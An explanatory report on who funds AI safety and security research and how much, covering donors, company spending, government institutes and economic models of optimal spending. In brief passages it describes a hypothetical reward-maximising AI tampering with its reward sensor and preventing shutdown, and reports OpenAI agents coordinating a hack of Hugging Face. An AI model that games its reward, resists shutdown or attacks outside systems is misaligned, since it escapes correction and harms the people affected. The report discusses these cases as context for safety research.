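# Private and government funding for AI safety and security research, and the case for work outside national agendas

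## AI safety and security research and who pays for it

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own behaviour or through misuse. AI security research aims to protect AI systems from theft, tampering and attack, and to anticipate attacks that people carry out with AI. Philanthropic donors, AI companies and governments pay for this work. For most of the field's short history, a small group of donors paid for most of the safety research done outside the companies. Governments did not become significant funders until the end of 2023.

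### What the research consists of

Some of the first academic grants in AI safety, made in 2015, went to teams working on AI systems that would learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) lists three such projects, at institutions including UC Berkeley and Oxford. The projects address the difficulty of specifying a goal in full. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, gave an example in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A system that learns by maximising a reward signal, as a game-playing program maximises its score, might do best, if it became capable enough, by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and then stopping anyone from switching it off. It would have solved the problem its programmers specified but not the one they had in mind. This work is part of alignment,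 the branch of safety research that tries to make systems act as their developers and users intend.

One example of security research is measuring how long a hacking task an AI model can finish without human help. Government evaluators run such tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By early 2026 their estimate was 4.7 months, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). In a year, the length would nearly triple at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second, a difference that matters to people who run hospital networks and power grids.

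In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two fields by intent, with safety dealing with accidents and security with adversaries. They give an example from communications. To guard against noise, a sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the recipient recomputes to detect errors. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can recompute it to match the altered text, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

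The line between AI safety and AI security is unclear mostly for misuse. Under the definition Lin and colleagues propose, tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code is an attack, and therefore a security matter. The Paris Peace Forum treats misuse as primarily a safety matter, because important defences lie in how the model behaves. The broader definition of safety, which includes misuse, is probably more practical for tracking funding, since funders do not always separate the two fields. For example, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gives a single sum for technical safety, security and the training of new researchers.

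A single failure can also involve both safety and security. Someone who hijacks a self-driving car exploits a security hole and causes a safety accident. Over several days, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, while OpenAI had to deal with its own systems misbehaving. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped conduct an independent investigation of the hack, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety lab that studies, among other things, how to keep an AI system from doing damage even when its developers cannot be sure of its aims.

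### The three payers

The largest philanthropic funders of AI safety and security research are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, with AI as one cause among many. Good Ventures has no staff, and Coefficient Giving chooses most of its grants. The couple co-founded Coefficient Giving as Open Philanthropy, and it took its new name in November 2025, when it announced that it would work for many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its grantmakers find and assess projects. After a grantmaker investigates a proposal, a typical grant needs active approval from only one more person.

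Outside that arrangement, the couple have to justify the decision to almost no one. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford University's philanthropy centre, Stanford PACS, Tuna said that governments must justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropy faces fewer such constraints. She sees this as an advantage, because a donor can back research that may take decades to produce results. She also says that it means "constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet", which a critic could cite against philanthropy.

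AI companies fund their safety and security research with money from investors and customers. Their executives decide how much to spend on safety and which questions the safety teams pursue, and they answer to shareholders. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions in passing that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took on stock-market investors in autumn 2026. The companies also control the models that researchers want to study. Industry produced eighty-seven notable AI models in 2025 and universities produced one, according to a count that the Paris Peace Forum cites. Independent researchers who want to examine the most capable models therefore depend on access that a developer grants and can withdraw.

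Ministers and legislatures set public research budgets, and research agencies then choose among applications, usually with advice from other scientists. Because governments spend taxpayers' money, officials have to satisfy voters as well as the research community. The Paris Peace Forum observes that peer review makes a public grant defensible to scientists, but the review takes time. Governments can also pay for research without giving grants, by employing researchers in AI institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

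The three funding sources are not fully separate. Chen suspects, for instance, that much of the wealth of two large donors, Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, depends on AI.

### Public goods, spillovers and national agendas

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is a public good because any company can apply it, and doing so doesn't limit anyone else's use. The same method would not be a public good if its inventor kept it secret, and neither is a classified test result.

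Most countries in the G7, the group of large rich democracies, do not fund AI safety and security research themselves, according to the Paris Peace Forum, and their policies rest on evidence that others produce and finance. These countries benefit partly from spillovers, which are benefits of research that go to people other than those who paid for it.

A national research agenda is the set of goals that a government adopts for the research it funds, such as security, growth or technological leadership. These goals need not conflict with safety research, and national security can be a strong reason to pay for some of it. But a government that funds research to serve national goals has less reason to consider benefits to people abroad. Tuna makes this point about medicine in her interview with Stanford PACS, saying that diseases of the world's poorest people persist because companies see little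 profit in treating them and because rich countries' governments respond most to their own constituents. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since a dangerous AI system would threaten voters in rich countries too. It is closer for research whose benefits are far off or spread across every country.

### From a small circle of donors to government institutes

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the philanthropic side of the field to two small organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the development of AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. By 2005 its staff had come to fear that such a system could drive humanity extinct, and they changed course. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to study threats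 to human existence in general. Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, puts each organisation's budget at about $1 million a year.

The people around these institutes shared a culture as well as a concern about AI. Many came from transhumanism, which looks forward to a "posthuman" future, or from the rationalist community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings and the website LessWrong. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good, joined them in the early 2010s and brought major donors.

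Funding on a larger scale began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit, after a conference in Puerto Rico that January. FLI then issued the field's first formal call for proposals. Nearly 300 teams applied for a total of almost $100 million, and FLI had $6 million of Musk's money for the round. Open Philanthropy had been reading the applications with help from an adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. It added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund every proposal in the review panel's strongest group, and 37 projects went ahead.

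The funder's own write-up of that grant shows how small and closely connected the field was. MIRI had submitted two proposals. Its executive director shared a house with two of the funder's analysts, and his predecessor at MIRI had become an analyst there too. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. The funder disclosed all this unprompted and judged that the panel had not unduly favoured either the existing safety community or mainstream academics. Some of these ties were probably unavoidable in such a young field.

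Musk then turned his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, which was a non-profit at the time. Writing in 2016, Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size, and he described the interested government funders as working "under heavy constraints". Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority that year. Karnofsky put the chance of AI bringing a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. He thought this was enough to act on, given the stakes and how few people were working on the problem.

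Campos and Schiff see influence passing in these years from MIRI's circle to Karnofsky, Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano. MIRI's circle held that alignment was extremely hard and that AI might advance suddenly. Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano thought the technical problems more tractable and expected more gradual progress. If they were right, it made sense to run experiments on existing systems, in close contact with the companies that built them. Open Philanthropy's money helped this outlook spread. By 2023 it had made about $330 million in grants to the field, for fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, including grants to MIRI and FHI. The chapter gets some details wrong (it calls OpenAI a subsidiary of Microsoft, which was an investor), but its account of the early donors matches what Open Philanthropy wrote at the time.

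Much of the early money went to training people. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000, in 2019, to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 per cohort, and it reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is an impressive return, but a chief executive's letter is unlikely to cover the grants that failed.

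The donors' own community disagreed over its closeness to industry. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and critics said the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and the risks that come with it. Defenders replied that without the grant OpenAI would have raised funds slightly earlier or from others, so the grant barely changed the pace of AI and may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's approach to safety. The dispute depends on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. Campos and Schiff treat it as one case of a wider problem. A donor to environmental causes can measure water quality or carbon emissions, but a catastrophe that never happens leaves no record of who prevented it. Funders of AI safety therefore rely on indirect signs of success, and their choice of signs depends on what they already believe about where AI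 is heading.

Those beliefs matter a great deal when one funder dominates. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes the criticism that ties to effective altruism and rationalism made the field ideologically uniform and shut out other voices. It adds that the field has since broadened, for example into technical work on AI governance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues found that close-knit networks and shared jargon gave the community its influence but also put it at risk of groupthink.

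AI safety drew public attention with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and late that year the United Kingdom set up the first national AI institute. Until then, according to the Paris Peace Forum, a "small circle" of specialised donors and a few programme officers had sustained safety research as a niche. Canada launched an institute in 2024 and France in January 2025, and Germany approved one in June 2026. The Forum finds that funding is still mainly private and philanthropic. Donors are also giving more. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

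A donor's money adds little where a company would have done the work anyway. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) tries to predict which safety research companies are likely to pursue, but acknowledges that such a prediction cannot settle who should fund what. A donor or government must also ask how promising the research is, whether it might do harm, and whether they are the right institution to fund it. Even if paying for public goods is the state's job, there is a case for other funders, because governments choose research with national goals in view and must defend their choices to voters and reviewers. If governments alone decided, some research that falls outside those goals or is hard to defend might go unstudied.

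## How much is spent and how underfunding is measured

Thirteen philanthropic funders gave roughly $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These figures are totals of the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where people fund safety projects in public. The totals exclude government funding and AI companies' own research, and they mix completed grants with plans and guesses.

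### Donors' giving since 2023

The AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which at the time mainly distributed Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, known for small grants to individuals, gave about $4 million. Rough estimates for companies and universities bring the 2023 total to around $120 million.

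Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since increased its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training programmes, for example) from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. That would be about three times everything it gave to the field up to 2023. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Some of the apparent jump between 2023 and 2024 probably comes from a change in measurement, because the $46 million counts published grants and the later figures are the funder's own totals.

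Other donors are growing too. The table gives Manifund's figures for the eight largest funders and combines the remaining five.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its plan for catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target since removed from its website |
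| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100m | A goal in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Five others | $17m | $53m | Mostly estimates |

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and Astralis pools money from more than a dozen of them. These three funders and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, account for $650 million of the 2026 total, about a third. The $650 million is based on an estimate, a deleted target, an upper limit and a job advertisement. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November.

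Even so, giving has risen a great deal. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much this year, across all its causes, as in the whole of last year. Its share of the donors' total is still expected to fall from 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026.

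### What AI companies spend on safety

AI companies rarely say what they spend on safety, so outsiders have estimated it from staff numbers. A simple estimate for 2023 multiplied the number of safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. It came to about $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

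The same method gives a much larger figure now. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Her count came to roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000, or 3.4 per cent, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The 2023 calculation assumed $400,000 to $600,000 a person for the three larger companies. At that rate, those 373 people would cost between $149 million and $224 million a year. But there is no agreed definition of a safety employee, so an engineer who spends half the week on safety could count fully or not at all.

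Counting only salaries also leaves out most of the computing power, or compute, that safety experiments use. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to see how AI companies allocate their compute, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of its own allocation. Safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

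Converting that percentage into dollars requires guessing how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Much of that compute serves customers. If half of the spending went to research and development, 6 per cent of that half would be about $1.2 billion a year. If only a tenth did, the figure would be $240 million. Both figures assume that one week in July was typical and rely on Anthropic's own view of what counts as safety work. Still, even the lower figure exceeds the combined cost of all the safety employees in Olson's count, so estimates based on staff alone probably miss most of what the companies spend.

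OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent in compute overhead, according to an August report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is a safety expense, but monitoring systems that are already running is not research. A company that counted it as safety spending could report a very large total without funding any new studies.

Another measure is the share of AI companies' publications that deal with safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated this share by using an AI model to sort 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. The share fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, the reverse of what the companies' reputations would suggest. These figures don't measure spending, and they are weak evidence of effort because the analysis counts a short blog post the same as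 a year-long project. The fall at Anthropic may also only mean that its product teams have begun to publish more.

### Why totals mislead

A funding commitment can cover several years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported recommending more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together these add about $138 million to a total of commitments but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million to a new safety fund over three to seven years, which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year.

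Promised money may also arrive late or never. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, the money does not seem to have materialised, and the plan has disappeared from the fund's website.

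Published grants err in the other direction, because funders often publish them late. Coefficient Giving's public records for its two relevant funds showed $287 million for 2026 in Manifund's November update, less than the organisation says it committed in August alone. The $160 million it approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation and its largest AI safety grant ever, was missing from the records. For 2025 there are three different totals for this one funder:

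- $351 million is Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.
- $324 million is the sum of published grants from its main AI fund.
- $409 million adds a second fund for global catastrophic risks, and this is the figure in Manifund's table.

None of these figures is wrong, but the growth in giving depends on which one is the starting point. The $1 billion expected for 2026 is about three times the $324 million for 2025, but less than two and a half times $409 million.

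Double counting has little effect on the 2026 total. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and is passing about $2 million of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons, which recommends grants on behalf of several donors. Manifund's table includes that money in the entries for both Lightcone Commons and the fund's successor. Coefficient Giving made a $25.6 million grant in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, so the same dollar may appear under Coefficient Giving in 2025 and under BlueDot in 2026. Removing BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the successor fund would cut the 2026 total by $68 million, or less than 4 per cent.

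Double counting can matter more when someone adds public and private funding together. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Counting that $5 million under both funders would overstate the programme's funding by a quarter.

Some large sums are hard to count in any funding total. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised five years of compute, which it values at $250 million, for safety and security research in the UK. Providing it may cost Nvidia much less. Italy's 2025 AI law set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but the Paris Peace Forum notes that the money goes to companies through venture capital, not to open research.

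### What counts as safety

The choice of definition can change a total far more than double counting does. Estimates of what universities contributed to AI safety in 2023 ranged from $220,000 to $64 million. The low estimate covered only academics close to effective altruism, while the high one also included other university research on safety.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) shows how much a broad definition of AI safety can include. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to eleven influential ones, then narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail on corrupted pictures, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI agent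 would let people correct it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research continues a long engineering tradition and that the field should not define itself by the risk of human extinction. On that view, a funding total based on a few specialised donors misses most of the people working on safety. But their sample is also skewed, because the search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and the online forums where much alignment research first appears. A definition limited to serious harm would also exclude much of the work they found, since a system can be unreliable without being dangerous, as when a photo app mislabels blurry pictures.

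Donors' own categories cause a similar problem. Manifund's AI safety table includes Macroscopic's full $100 million for 2026, but that is the most Macroscopic plans to give to all its causes, which include animal welfare and democracy.

Critics of the field have also produced totals. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt maps organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, including hundreds that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Fortune (2025) reported that, by her count, Moskovitz, Tallinn and other donors connected to effective altruism had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing "existential risk" from AI. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, used her work to argue that donors had manufactured public distrust of the technology. Her count may be useful for tracing political influence, but it doesn't isolate research spending because it also includes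 advocacy.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported much larger sums, saying that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's coverage of that report deceptive. The $5.9 billion is close to what Tuna and Moskovitz have given to all causes, which suggests it includes a lot of money unrelated to AI.

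Trace, a public database that Manifund (2026) compiles from grant lists, tax filings and other records, is easier to check because readers can find and exclude any grant they don't consider safety research. On 1 November 2026 it listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,900 grants, some dating back to 2007, up from $2.8 billion at its launch in August. Manifund is open about Trace's weaknesses. An AI system assigns most of the labels that separate AI safety from other causes, and Manifund fills in "best guesses" for funders that do not report their grants. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, itemised grants make up only 9 per cent of the $47 million in the database.

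### Two ratios recalculated

According to the Paris Peace Forum, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded safety and security research for every $400 the world invests each year in advancing AI, but the figures in its reference note suggest a wider gap. The note lists about $200 million a year in philanthropy and, citing Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), "hundreds of billions of dollars" in investment. A ratio of 1 to 400 would imply only $80 billion of investment. With $200 billion, the ratio would be 1 to 1,000.

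The $200 million figure was also out of date when the Forum published its paper in July 2026. It is close to what Coefficient Giving ($168 million) and SFF ($41 million) gave together in 2024. In 2025, donors gave $566 million and AI companies took in more than $200 billion of funding, according to S&P Global (2026) for the latter figure, a ratio of about 1 to 350. The Forum's ratio is roughly right for 2025, but only because its figures for philanthropy and investment are both low.

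The ratio for 2026 depends on how fast investment has grown. If donors give $1.85 billion, the ratio would be about 1 to 110 with investment still at $200 billion, and would stay at 1 to 400 with investment at about $740 billion. The true ratio is probably between the two, since Anthropic alone is spending almost $40 billion a year on compute at its current rate. S&P Global's measure is imperfect because it counts money that AI companies raised, which leaves out what a company like Google pays from its own profits.

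The ratio also compares all of the investment with only part of the safety spending. If Anthropic's safety compute is worth $1.2 billion a year, including it would raise the safety total by about two-thirds. It belongs in an estimate of all safety work, but not in an estimate of independent research.

The other well-known ratio compares AI safety with climate change. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to new donors, estimates that climate philanthropy was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. The main donors' known giving in 2024 was much lower, at about $245 million from Coefficient Giving, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview (which gave less than $30 million). Using that total, climate philanthropy would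 have been 37 to 61 times as large. Coefficient Giving may have used a broader definition that includes policy work, or assumed large sums from other donors. Otherwise, its appeal understated the gap.

Based on Manifund's totals, climate philanthropy at its 2023 level would be 16 to 26 times AI safety giving in 2025, and only 5 to 8 times in 2026. These ratios would be higher if climate giving has grown since 2023, but the "20 times" claim is probably still far too high today.

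### The size of the risk and the next dollar

Even an accurate ratio would not prove that AI safety is underfunded. A city might spend $400 on new buildings for every dollar it spends on fire inspections. Whether it spends too little on inspections depends on how likely fires are, how much damage they do, and how many of them one more inspector would prevent. If the existing inspectors already catch nearly every fault, that ratio may be fine.

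People disagree widely about the size of the risk from AI, and the value of safety work depends on how large that risk is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model with a rule for moving compute from customers to safety research. In the model, the same rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent if the initial danger is high, but from 25 to 14 per cent if it is lower.

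There is little evidence about what additional funding would achieve, and much of it comes from people who raise or distribute the money. Small grant rounds give some indication. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a project under Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received no money in that round. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

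These rejections suggest that good small projects do go unfunded, although a reviewer's endorsement doesn't show that a project would have reduced any risk, and some applicants may have found funding elsewhere. They are weak evidence about the field's total budget, because funding all 58 projects at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million, a tiny fraction of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit this year. The projects probably lacked someone with the time to assess them and the authority to fund them.

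Coefficient Giving describes a similar limit in its own work. It expects to keep turning down good proposals, but it says the main obstacle to doing more is staff time, and it sees more promising projects than people to carry them out. If that is right, suddenly doubling donations would buy less than twice as much research, at least at first. Coefficient Giving concludes that donors should give early, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well.

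In its 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving made a stronger claim about the value of additional funding, saying it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. Coefficient Giving was seeking donors, so it had an interest in saying this, and the estimate predates the growth of 2026. The estimate also compares one donor's grants with another's, so it doesn't show that either is a better use of money than malaria prevention, for example.

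The reasons behind the estimate are more informative than the number. Some promising projects fall outside what Good Ventures is willing to fund. Policy groups gain credibility from donors who share their politics or region, and many grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. For those grantees, a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give another dollar. These are arguments for more varied funders, and they could hold even if the field already had enough money in total.

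## Why companies and countries may spend too little on safety

A company that funds safety research pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. It may therefore turn down research that would be worth far more to everyone than it costs. Countries can have a similar reason to spend too little, because research that one country funds also protects the others.

### Why a company may hold back

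Companies may spend too little on safety research because some of the benefit goes to rivals. The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that companies do too little basic research because competitors can use the results without paying for them. For instance, a rival can copy a published method for detecting deception and pay little more than the cost of running it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects this problem to be worst for exploratory work, such as designing AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. Companies have more reason to refine methods they already use, because the improvements can go straight into their next product.

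Much of the harm from a serious accident would also fall on people outside the company. If an AI agent shut down a regional power grid, hospitals, shops and households would bear most of the losses. Courts can order the company to compensate them, but it can't pay more than it has. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion of damage could cover at most a fifth of it, and any damage beyond the first trillion would cost its owners nothing. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

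In 2025, Trout examined which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He found that Google's parent company and Microsoft could pay easily, while several start-ups would probably go bankrupt. He was unsure about Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. So for the largest companies, the limit on what they can pay matters mainly in disasters that cost much more than $20 billion.

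Trout thinks the race for customers distorts companies' choices more than the limit on their losses does. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said that each company expects the others to carry on even if it slows down, and may also believe it is safer than they are. A company that thinks this way will keep racing even if its executives take the danger seriously. Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or finished them only after releasing a model.

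### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a research project would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the project is worth $10,000 to each person (0.1 per cent of $10 million). A company worth $1 trillion would lose everything in the catastrophe, so the project is worth $1 billion to the company (0.1 per cent of $1 trillion).

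| Who decides | What they count | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own value of $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| A small rich country | 5 million residents | $50 billion |
| The United States | 340 million residents | $3.4 trillion |
| All countries together | 8.2 billion people | $82 trillion |

If the project cost $2 billion, a company that cared only about its own value would refuse to pay for it, even though Americans alone would gain 1,700 times the cost. The company's owners would also value the project for helping to keep them alive, but that adds only $10,000 per owner, which hardly changes the decision unless the company has a very large number of owners.

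A US government that counted only Americans would leave out 96 per cent of the people the project protects. The last row of the table values every life at the American figure, but governments of poorer countries generally use lower values. If the value of a life were proportional to income, the world total would be nearer $14 trillion, since the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. With either valuation, most of the benefit goes to people abroad.

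The project would still be well worth funding for the United States alone, and even the small country would gain 25 times the cost. Ignoring benefits to foreigners changes the decision only for research with smaller benefits. Suppose another $10 billion of research would bring Americans $5 billion in benefits. The United States would not fund it, although the benefit to everyone, with all lives valued equally, would be about $120 billion.

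Countries may also decline to pay because they hope that someone else will. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this free-riding, and compare AI safety with a stable climate and the eradication of disease, which also benefit countries that did nothing to achieve them. But they add that some states may form what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, meaning that they gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. The United States fits that description in the example. Free-riding therefore explains low spending by small countries better than low spending by the United States.

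Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety methods also make AI systems more capable, so a government may not want to share them with a rival. They also worry that if safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most capable systems may feel less accountable for it.

Such research can be worthwhile even for a government that gives no weight to foreigners or distant generations. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much higher government spending on preventing catastrophes. They contrast this with a common argument from longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions. That argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so a democratic government could not use it. If Shulman and Thornley are right, governments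 are spending too little even by the standards they apply to road safety and pollution.

### Jones's estimate of the right amount

The best-known attempt to estimate the right amount of spending is Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people and businesses cut back to avoid the disease. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be reasonable. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount for Covid.

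His model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that period, a catastrophe either kills everyone or never comes. More spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, x is the amount spent, and α is how well the spending works. The person should keep spending until the extra chance of survival from one more dollar is worth no more than the consumption that dollar could otherwise buy.

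Jones's main scenario uses these assumptions:

- The risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything.
- Spending could remove at most half of it.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- The rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption, which corresponds to $10 million.

With these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is half as large, optimal spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP. Placing some value on one future generation raises it to 29.5 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.1 per cent, optimal spending is zero.

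Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs, which led to his main conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In the United States, that would be more than $310 billion a year.

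However, the main scenario is inconsistent with its own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 a person. This lowers each person's risk of dying by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life, so each person would pay four times what the protection is worth.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of income, which makes a life seem ten times as valuable relative to income as it should be. Correcting this changes the recommendation as much as cutting the risk to a tenth would. The main scenario, which assumes a 1 per cent risk, would then recommend spending nothing, as Jones reports for a 0.1 per cent risk. Jones's published chapter keeps the 1 per cent headline.

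After the correction, spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the optimal spending in the model is 8.3 per cent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. So very large spending can still be justified, but only for people who think the risk is several times higher than Jones assumed.

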